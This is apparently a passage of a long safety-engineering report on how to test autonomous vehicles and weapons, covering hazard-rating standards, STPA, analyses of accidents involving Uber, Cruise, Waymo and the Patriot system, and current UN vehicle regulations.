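The risk sum requires few of these runs. If the taxi loses the command in one encounter out of 10,000, the fault and the cyclist coincide once in 500,000 hours. The backup could then fail one time in ten and stay within the same share of the risk limit as before, and 30 runs without a failure would be enough to show that it doesn't fail more often. But this depends on the fault being that rare, which simulation can't establish. The ASIL is meant to ensure that engineers build and check the brakes carefully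 enough to justify assuming such a low fault rate.

### How far can the ratings be trusted?

The three answers for the cyclist were not unusual. Electronic Design gives the example of black ice on a bridge, which is much more likely in Manitoba than in Florida. Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014) argue in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* that an accident typically requires several conditions to coincide with the fault, so analysts should rate the combination rather than one condition at a time. For the cyclist, they would rate the turn, the lorry and the bicycle together.

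Their argument is right about any single accident, but it lets an analyst easily lower the ASIL, deliberately or not, by splitting up a situation. For example, the analyst could divide the turn into separate cases for a hidden cyclist, a hidden motorcyclist and a hidden pedestrian. Each case is rarer than the whole group, so each may get a lower exposure class. If the analyst then takes the worst of the separate levels, the lost brake command looks less dangerous, although nothing about the taxi has changed. The risk sum doesn't have this flaw, because the frequencies of the parts add up to the frequency of the whole. Teams that use the classes should therefore group all the situations in which the same fault does the same kind of harm.

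Some evidence on how well engineers agree comes from *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 ratings from real industrial projects, all for a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. Two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. Teams working from scratch would probably agree less, because these engineers had trained on the same definitions and were reviewing existing analyses. The 90% figure covers written descriptions as well as ratings.

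Wu and colleagues then gave nine AI models the same work. The models were good at identifying the people at risk but poor at choosing the classes. The best model scored 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each ASIL equal weight. Many of the mistakes came from rating controllability. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models made the dangerous error of assigning no ASIL in 41% of the cases that needed one, compared with 15% without the written reasoning. The test included GPT-5.5 but none of the strongest models released since, so it is better evidence about where to check an AI's ratings than about what AI can do now.

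Engineers can log how often the fleet's cars turn across a cyclist who appears late, then use that measured frequency in place of the exposure class. Until they have that data, they should calculate the number of runs for both the most likely exposure and the highest plausible one.

Better data can't fix controllability in the same way. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, observe that automation undermines the idea that human control is a main defence against hazards. Without a driver, nearly every hazard that needs quick action is rated C3, so the rating hardly helps to rank them. Kugler Maag notes that the person who reacts can be someone other than the driver, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, but an analysis that relies on this puts the burden of avoiding harm on the people the car endangers.

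It is safer to choose C3 and include the measured failure rate of the taxi's backup system in the sum as part of $p_i$. Choosing C1 by treating the backup as the driver would assume that it works before the team has tested it.

### ISO 21448: hazards with nothing broken

The taxi can also fail the test when its brakes work perfectly. At 25 km/h, it travels 2.1 metres before it reacts and another 3.4 metres while it brakes, so it stops only half a metre short of the cyclist's path, which is too close to pass. Because no part has malfunctioned, this problem falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

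ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Keep testing after updates | Change the design or restrict its use, then retest |
| **Unknown** | No need to search for these | Explore by analysis, simulation and driving |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups. The turn at 25 km/h is a known hazard, which the developers might fix by making the taxi slow to 18 km/h whenever something blocks its view. The 300,000 clean runs would then be the evidence for moving the scenario into the safe group.

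Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied a 2019 forerunner of the standard to a motorway system that drives by itself but can ask a person to take over. They listed 59 conditions in which the sensors or software might fall short and 22 ways a driver might misuse the system. For example, a car that can't detect the lane markings may follow the car ahead, which is dangerous if that car is swerving. They found this case by going through the categories that US investigators use to record fatal crashes. They also listed 210 features for building scenarios, but did no simulation themselves.

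Unknown hazards are much harder to test for, because nobody can write a scenario for them. The experts whom Becker, Brewer and Yount interviewed combined analysis, road tests and simulation. For instance, a road test might turn up a cyclist towing a long trailer, and the team could then simulate hundreds of variations with different trailers, speeds and angles. The experts agreed that developers will probably never find all the unknown hazards.

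A team can use the Good–Turing rule from statistics to estimate how often new kinds of hazardous event will turn up. The rate is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven. If a fleet has driven a million miles and met 50 kinds exactly once, it should expect another new kind about every 20,000 miles. This estimate is a useful measure of progress, but it doesn't predict how deadly the next kind will be, and it applies only to the roads and weather in which the fleet has been driving.

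### MIL-STD-882E: how much does the software control?

*MIL-STD-882E* is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, programmes must use it to assess hazards from autonomous weapons and AI. The standard rates each hazard on four levels of severity and six of probability. The worst severity, "catastrophic", includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability runs from "frequent" to "eliminated". A table then assigns each combination a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

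A single probability level can cover a very wide range. In the previous version of the standard, "remote" covered everything from one in a million to one in a thousand over the life of a single item. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, the committee that chose these numbers had too few levels to go down in steps of ten, so it skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million, which seemed "unapproachable". One hazard could therefore need 1,000 times as many test runs as another with the same rating. The risk across a fleet is also higher than the figure for one item. If each of 1,000 drones has a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal error in its lifetime, the fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one.

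Under the standard, an assessment of software "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a brake pad does. Analysts instead combine severity with how much control the software has, using five categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault-tolerant (something else can take over), influential (the software only informs a decision) and no safety impact.

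The risk analysis produces a criticality index, which sets the minimum work needed to assess the software, according to LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools. Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe gets the strictest index, so engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

This method avoids inventing a failure probability for code that nobody has run, and it directs the most testing effort to the software that people are least able to stop. But it doesn't determine how many runs are enough or which scenarios to run. The software's category can also change during a mission. The software that releases a drone's weapon might count as semi-autonomous while an operator has time to stop an attack. But nobody can intervene if the radio link fails, so the team should rate the software as autonomous from the start.

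### STPA: accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the assumption that accidents can happen even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back.
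3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the command is missing, giving it is dangerous, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, and what could stop a safe one from taking effect.

In the fourth step, analysts look closely at the controller's "process model", its stored picture of the situation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, producing a signal that looks like a touchdown. The computer registers that the craft is on the ground and switches off the thrusters in mid-air. The sensor and the computer both work as designed, so a search for broken parts could easily miss the cause.

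### A drone that loses its link after an abort order

Suppose a patrol drone is about to attack a vehicle when the operator sees a child beside it and sends an abort order. The drone receives the order, and then the link fails.

The loss to prevent is the death of a civilian, and the hazard is a drone that attacks after the operator has withdrawn permission. In the control structure, the operator sends orders through a ground station and a radio link to the drone's mission software. The mission software sends commands to the flight controls and to the unit that releases the weapon. Camera images and confirmations travel back to the operator. One of the mission software's commands is "hold fire", and it can be unsafe in all four ways:

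| Type | Unsafe "hold fire" command |
|---|---|
| Missing | The software doesn't send it after the abort order arrives |
| Dangerous to give | The software sends it because of a fake abort order, and an enemy missile launcher survives to fire |
| Wrong timing | The software sends it after the weapon has left |
| Wrong duration | The software cancels it when the link fails |

The analysts take the last row and look for causes. The software might have the wrong information or a bad rule, such as "if the link fails, resume the last mission that the operator confirmed". The command might not reach the weapon, or the release unit might ignore it. Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for this step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps in the list of causes.

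Suppose the analysts find that the software carries out an abort order at once but takes 0.4 seconds to save it to the mission file. When the link fails, a separate routine reloads the file and continues the mission. If the link fails within those 0.4 seconds, the file still contains the attack, so the drone turns back towards the vehicle. The operator, who has lost the picture, may assume that the order worked.

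The test needs the drone's real mission software and lost-link routine, because a simplified version would probably save the order instantly. The simulator sends the abort order 30 seconds before the planned attack, then cuts the link at a random moment in the next five seconds. The outage lasts anywhere from one second to half an hour. The drone passes if it leaves the area, reports the abort when the link returns, and never releases the weapon without a newer order to attack.

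The analysis greatly reduces the number of runs needed to find the fault. If the team cut the link at a random moment in a 30-minute mission, it would hit the 0.4-second window on average once in 4,500 runs and would need about 13,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the team cuts the link at a random moment in the five seconds after the order, 8% of runs hit the window, and 36 runs are enough for the same chance. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends simulating network failures, and the team can use STPA to identify when a failure would matter.

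Critics often object that STPA gives no probabilities. The Department of Defense lists this as a limitation and adds that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise. The lack of a probability matters little for the drone, because the fault happens every time the link fails within the window. The only uncertainty is how often the link fails then, and an enemy who starts jamming whenever the operator transmits could make such failures common. The sensible pass mark is zero failures, and saving the order before doing anything else is an easy fix.

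The objection is stronger when a team has more scenarios than it can test. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 129 unsafe scenarios from an analysis of a fully automated vehicle at Continental, a car-parts maker. STPA provides the list of scenarios for the risk sum, but the team still has to estimate their frequencies and severities to decide whether to run each one 30 times or 300,000 times.

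### Which method finds the most hazards?

The main alternatives to STPA are older. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply prompts such as "more than intended" or "incorrect direction" to each function.

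Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three of the methods. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on a different system each time. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students wrote safety requirements for the software, so the experiment counted requirements rather than hazards:

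| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements and the most types of requirement, but it took the longest. Per minute of work, it still found the most requirements, while FMEA was slightly ahead on types. The lead on requirements may not mean much, because the first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found by two methods was counted twice. If so, the column measures how much each group wrote, and a long list of obvious requirements would score well. The range of types is more informative, although it comes from only three group reports per method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

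Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that brakes automatically to avoid a collision. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Thirteen were common to both, making 30 in total. Only STPA revealed that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason, and only FMEA revealed that an attacker could pose as a measuring device. One researcher had done the STPA for an earlier study, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the methods.

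The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA found 13 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or 59%. If it found the same share of all hazards, the 21 it found would be 59% of about 36, which is six more than the combined list. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard to find with one method is likely to be hard to find with the other.

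Raw counts can mislead in other ways. In the lane-keeping study, Becker and colleagues found 153 malfunctions with HAZOP, 113 of which could lead to a hazard, but only 48 unsafe commands with STPA. But they had used an algorithm to merge overlapping STPA results, and both methods led to practically the same five hazards for the whole vehicle. The Continental analysis listed 176 hazards, which probably has more to do with how finely it divided them than with how dangerous the vehicle was.

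The evidence therefore better supports using more than one method than choosing a single one. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses fault trees, FMEA, STPA and its own method for driving software. It values STPA for finding dangerous interactions between components when those interactions aren't obvious.

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a team that applied STPA before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The programme had already completed its compulsory safety reviews, but the team found 50 safety-critical issues that those reviews had missed. These included unclear rules for handing control between the person and the software, and a manoeuvre that was meant to make the handover safe but might itself have been unsafe. The findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures. No comparison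 team used another method, so the team may have found some of the issues because of the extra scrutiny rather than because it used STPA.

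## What did testing miss before known accidents?

Testing can miss a hazard in three ways. The team may never have listed it, may have listed it without testing it properly, or may have tested it in a simulator that produced wrong results. Each problem needs a different remedy. An incomplete list calls for better hazard analysis, but if the simulator is wrong, the team could double the number of tests and still miss the hazard. Official investigations are the best evidence of which problem occurred, although they usually describe the accident in much more detail than the earlier testing.

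### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published an unusually detailed account of the crash.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. At 45 mph (20 metres per second), the car would have needed about 29 metres to stop if it braked at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set. It therefore had nearly four seconds to start braking and still stop before reaching her.

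During that time, the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. It also had no rule for pedestrians who might intend to cross the road away from a crossing.

Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, and by then it was too late. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. If the brakes had applied the permitted force as soon as the software recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. The operator in the driver's seat, whose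 job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on a phone.

Uber knew that its cars would meet jaywalkers. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. But Uber had no formal safety plan and no safety manager dedicated to the risks of road testing, and it did not turn what the trainers knew about jaywalkers into a requirement for the software. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations.

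Uber had also removed two safeguards. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew from two people to one. Both decisions had practical reasons, but they left one person, who had very little to do, as the only protection if the software misjudged a pedestrian.

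After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in later track tests by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it. In Uber's own reconstruction, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact.

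A simulator could have staged the situation, but not every simulator would have exposed the fault in the old software. That software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. A simulator that gives the software the correct label for every object would never have triggered the relabelling, and the car might have passed the test. The team would have needed realistic sensor data of a person pushing a bicycle at night, or a test that deliberately changed the labels. An STPA analyst who asks what could make the software's model of the road wrong should think of the second test fairly quickly.

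### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

According to the recall report that Cruise filed in November 2023, the software mistook the crash for a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor side collision but dangerous when somebody is under the car. Cruise changed the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind.

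The public documents don't show whether Cruise had listed the hazard. Its engineers had written the rule for pulling over after a collision, but they seem not to have considered what would happen if the car misidentified the type of collision.

Many simulated tests could not have revealed this fault. In the parked-van example from the first section, the run ends when the car stops or hits something, which is a natural rule for a test of crash avoidance. To expose Cruise's fault, the simulation has to continue after the impact, model a person lying where the sensors have a poor view, and score what the car does next. Waiting for such a collision on the road was hardly practical, because Cruise estimated that one with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

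### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's taxis slowed down or stopped for these buses but then drove past them too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The taxis already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on to clear the way. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous on its own.

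Waymo noticed the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September, while monitoring its fleet. It found the cause in October, updated every car by 17 November and recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would. Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

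The hazard was well known, and the original fault should have been easy to simulate. The simulator needed a bus that stayed stopped for as long as a real one does, and a scoring rule that failed any car that set off before the stop arm retracted. It did not need especially realistic images, because the cars had typically reacted to the bus before passing it. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the problem. Waymo's report doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed, so outsiders can't tell whether the team left out this scenario, ended it too early or ran it with an unrealistic bus.

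Random driving in a simulator would have been a poor way to find the fault. NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, twelve citations in about eight and a half weeks is about one for every 1.4 million miles. There were probably more violations than citations, but a targeted test would still have needed far less simulated driving.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry has not reached a finding.

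At least one of these incidents involved a remote assistant as well as the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account is preliminary, and NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

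If the simulated remote assistant is always right, the simulator can't show whether the car follows a wrong answer that its own cameras contradict. The team could test this by making the assistant give wrong answers in some runs.

Waymo wrote that it deployed the update after "successful validation", but did not describe the method. A validation can miss a remaining fault if it includes too few tests. If an updated car still drove off too early at one bus stop in 500, it would have a 67% chance of completing 200 simulated stops without an error. A validation can also miss a fault if it covers only the cause that engineers have already found.

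### Floods, closed lanes and traffic officers

Waymo has issued several more recalls in 2026. On 20 April, an empty taxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes this as a problem on higher-speed roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

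Floods were also a known hazard. Waymo's announcement of its World Model, the learned simulator described earlier, includes a simulated flooded cul-de-sac. But passing a test there would be little evidence of how the car would behave on a 40 mph road, where the software responded differently. Because the car had detected the water, more realistic images of floods might not have helped. The team needed to vary the speed limit in its tests and require the car to stop.

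NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to recognise closures. Then, on one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes because the software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

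*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more cases between 1 October and 9 November. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these cases and was still working on a permanent remedy in late November.

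The 24 cases are not independent. Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software probably met much the same signs and cones and made the same mistake. Still, Waymo must have known about the hazard after April. Either the tests of the two remedies left out the kinds of closure that the cars encountered next, or the simulated closures were easier to recognise than the real ones.

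The other November recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily hid the officer. A test in which the officer stays visible would not reveal this problem. A team could add a passing lorry that briefly hides the officer and check whether the car still obeys the last signal.

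NHTSA's July 2026 warning about emergency scenes, described earlier, belongs with these cases. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, points out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move stranded cars. A company may have assumed that somebody at the scene would move the car, and a simulation that ends once the car has parked itself would not test that assumption.

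### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can engage targets automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the system appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

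The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and it classified the aircraft as one. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The crew had also learned to react quickly and trust the system.

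The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, the board wrote in its summary that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that the batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. An Army briefing found a related problem in training. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

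That training reflected the more frightening threat, but there were many friendly aircraft over Iraq. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, so three serious misidentifications is about one per 14,000 flights. A system with that error rate could perform very well in an exercise with a few dozen aircraft and still kill friendly crews in a war.

A simulator with real Patriot hardware could have tested this. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 14,000 flights, testers would need about 41,000 simulated flights, or about 820 runs with 50 friendly aircraft each. Many of the real flights never came near a Patriot, so the true error rate per encounter was higher and fewer runs would have been enough. But the simulation would need to include some aircraft with broken transponders and some batteries cut off from the wider network, because the Tornado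 would have identified itself if everything had worked.

In this case, however, a lack of testing may not have been the problem. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor identification of friendly aircraft was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it properly.

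### Navy boats and a cruiser

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In one, off California, a boat stalled and another ran into its side and over its deck. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers.

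A team could easily simulate the collision by stopping one boat without warning and checking whether the next one avoids it. But a simulator that runs only one company's software would leave out the connection between suppliers, where some of the problems apparently arose. The Navy has not published an investigation that fully explains the causes, so it would be premature to say which tests were missing. The accidents also happened during trials, which are partly meant to find such faults.

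In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. Both aviators survived. The captain gave the order to fire, so this doesn't count as a failure of an autonomous weapon. But the Navy's investigation criticised how little the cruiser had trained with the rest of its strike group. A simulated test of the combat system that left out the crew and the aircraft they work with would not have revealed that weakness.

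### Which fault was it?

The table gives the most plausible reading of each case for which there is enough evidence to attempt one:

| Case | Was the hazard known beforehand? | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, jaywalking pedestrian | Yes, from operator training | Listed for operators, but not properly tested in the software |
| Cruise, movement after a crash | No public evidence that it was | Never listed |
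| Waymo, school buses before the update | Yes | Not properly retested after a software change |
| Waymo, school buses after the update | Yes | Unclear, with at least one error by a remote assistant |
| Waymo, flooded fast road | Yes, at least in general | Not properly tested at higher speeds |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Yes, at the latest after April 2026 | Incomplete tests or a misleading simulator |
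| Patriot, friendly aircraft | Yes, from exercises | Found but not fixed |

The Patriot case doesn't fit any of the three faults. Exercises had exposed the weakness, but the institution kept using the system without an adequate repair. Better simulators or hazard lists would not help with that unless somebody has the authority to hold back a system until the problem is fixed.

Most of the others involved hazards that a competent analyst would have listed. The teams seem to have missed a detail that made the familiar hazard dangerous, such as a label that changes, a bus that waits longer or a road with a higher speed limit. A test plan with a single line for "school bus" or "flood" can therefore look complete while leaving out the dangerous version.

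None of these accidents clearly happened because a simulator produced a wrong result, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare. To prove one, investigators would need the results of simulations run before the accident, which companies seldom publish. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash describes two sets of simulations in detail, both run after the crash. Waymo's later violations around school buses are perhaps the best candidates for such an error, since they followed a validated update, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that validation was done in simulation.

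Accidents are also a selected sample, because they include only the hazards that testing failed to stop. The recall reports would look the same even if Waymo's simulators had caught 99 dangerous faults for every one that reached the road. The sample also over-represents companies that drive a lot and have to report their defects. Waymo appears so often partly because it runs far more driverless taxis than its American competitors, so a rival with fewer recalls may have driven fewer miles. Some cases are too recent to classify. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report on the school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months.

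All of these hazards look more obvious in hindsight than they were. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road is now a famous scenario, but in early 2018 it was one of many thousands that Uber could have tested. A fairer standard is whether the hazard appears in evidence from before the accident. The Uber and Patriot cases meet that standard because of the dummies on the training course and the exercises, respectively. There is no comparable public evidence for Cruise, so the claim that its engineers should have foreseen the dragging is weaker.

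The military evidence is much thinner than the evidence on cars. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the account of the Navy's boats comes from the press. American carmakers must report safety defects to a public regulator, but armed forces have no equivalent duty to publish faults in their weapons. The small number of known accidents with autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence of how well the weapons were tested.

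## What do current rules require?

This section compares the rules for self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons on four points: whether the developer must analyse the risks, whether simulation may count as evidence, whether somebody must validate the simulator, and who checks the work.

| Rule | Risk analysis | Simulation as evidence | Simulator validation | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
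| UN Regulation 185 (still a draft) | Required | Allowed alongside track and road tests | Required | A government approval authority |
| UN global technical regulation | Required where a country adopts it | Same | Same | Depends on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Required | Allowed | Required | An approval authority or its technical service |
| US federal vehicle law | Not required | No rule | No rule | The manufacturer, with federal investigations afterwards |
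| US policy on autonomous weapons | Required | Allowed, but not as the only operational test of a major weapon | Required | Mostly officials inside the Pentagon |
| Legal review under Article 36 | No method set | No rule | No rule | The government acquiring the weapon |

Britain and China are building national rules around the UN ones.

### Two UN texts with different legal force

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The other set, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement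 whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides separately whether to use it.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text, which it still called a draft, and gave them six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties disagree, and it will take effect on the day of adoption. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

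The rules will probably pass. The EU, Japan and the UK all support them, and if the agreement had, for example, 60 parties, 13 would have to object to block them.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Both texts require a safety management system, a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last vehicle goes out of service. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, the safety case must show that the manufacturer has identified and reduced the hazards and that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The rules therefore require a risk analysis but don't prescribe a method such as STPA.

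The safety case for the taxi from an earlier section, which turns across a hidden cyclist, might claim that the taxi fails in fewer than one in 100,000 such encounters. The evidence would include 300,000 simulated runs without a failure, track tests showing that the simulator models braking accurately, and traffic data on how often cyclists appear from behind lorries. The argument would explain why the simulated runs represent the streets where the taxi will operate.

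After approval, the company must monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and update its hazard analysis with what it learns. If the fleet encountered hidden cyclists ten times as often as the safety case assumed, the company would have to reconsider the claim based on that assumption.

The UN texts set no maximum crash rate. Sidley quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The general standard is that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) objects that comparing the vehicle with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. This is a serious problem because nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers.

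There are also good reasons not to set a single number. A slow shuttle on a private campus and a taxi on a city's main roads face different hazards, and the same limit might be trivial to meet for the shuttle and impossible to demonstrate for the taxi. AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the draft's emphasis on performance over prescriptive requirements. But without a number, the outcome of a safety case review depends heavily on the reviewer's skill.

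### How much testing is enough?

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185's passages on coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding, but the quoted passages are fairly clear. The manufacturer must explain how it found its scenarios and why it selected them. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's own parts, inside the operational design domain (ODD) and at its edges. The safety case must also set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".

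Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests, so a company can use one kind of test to fill a gap left by another. High mileage alone is not enough, but assessors do consider road tests, so Foretellix goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation.

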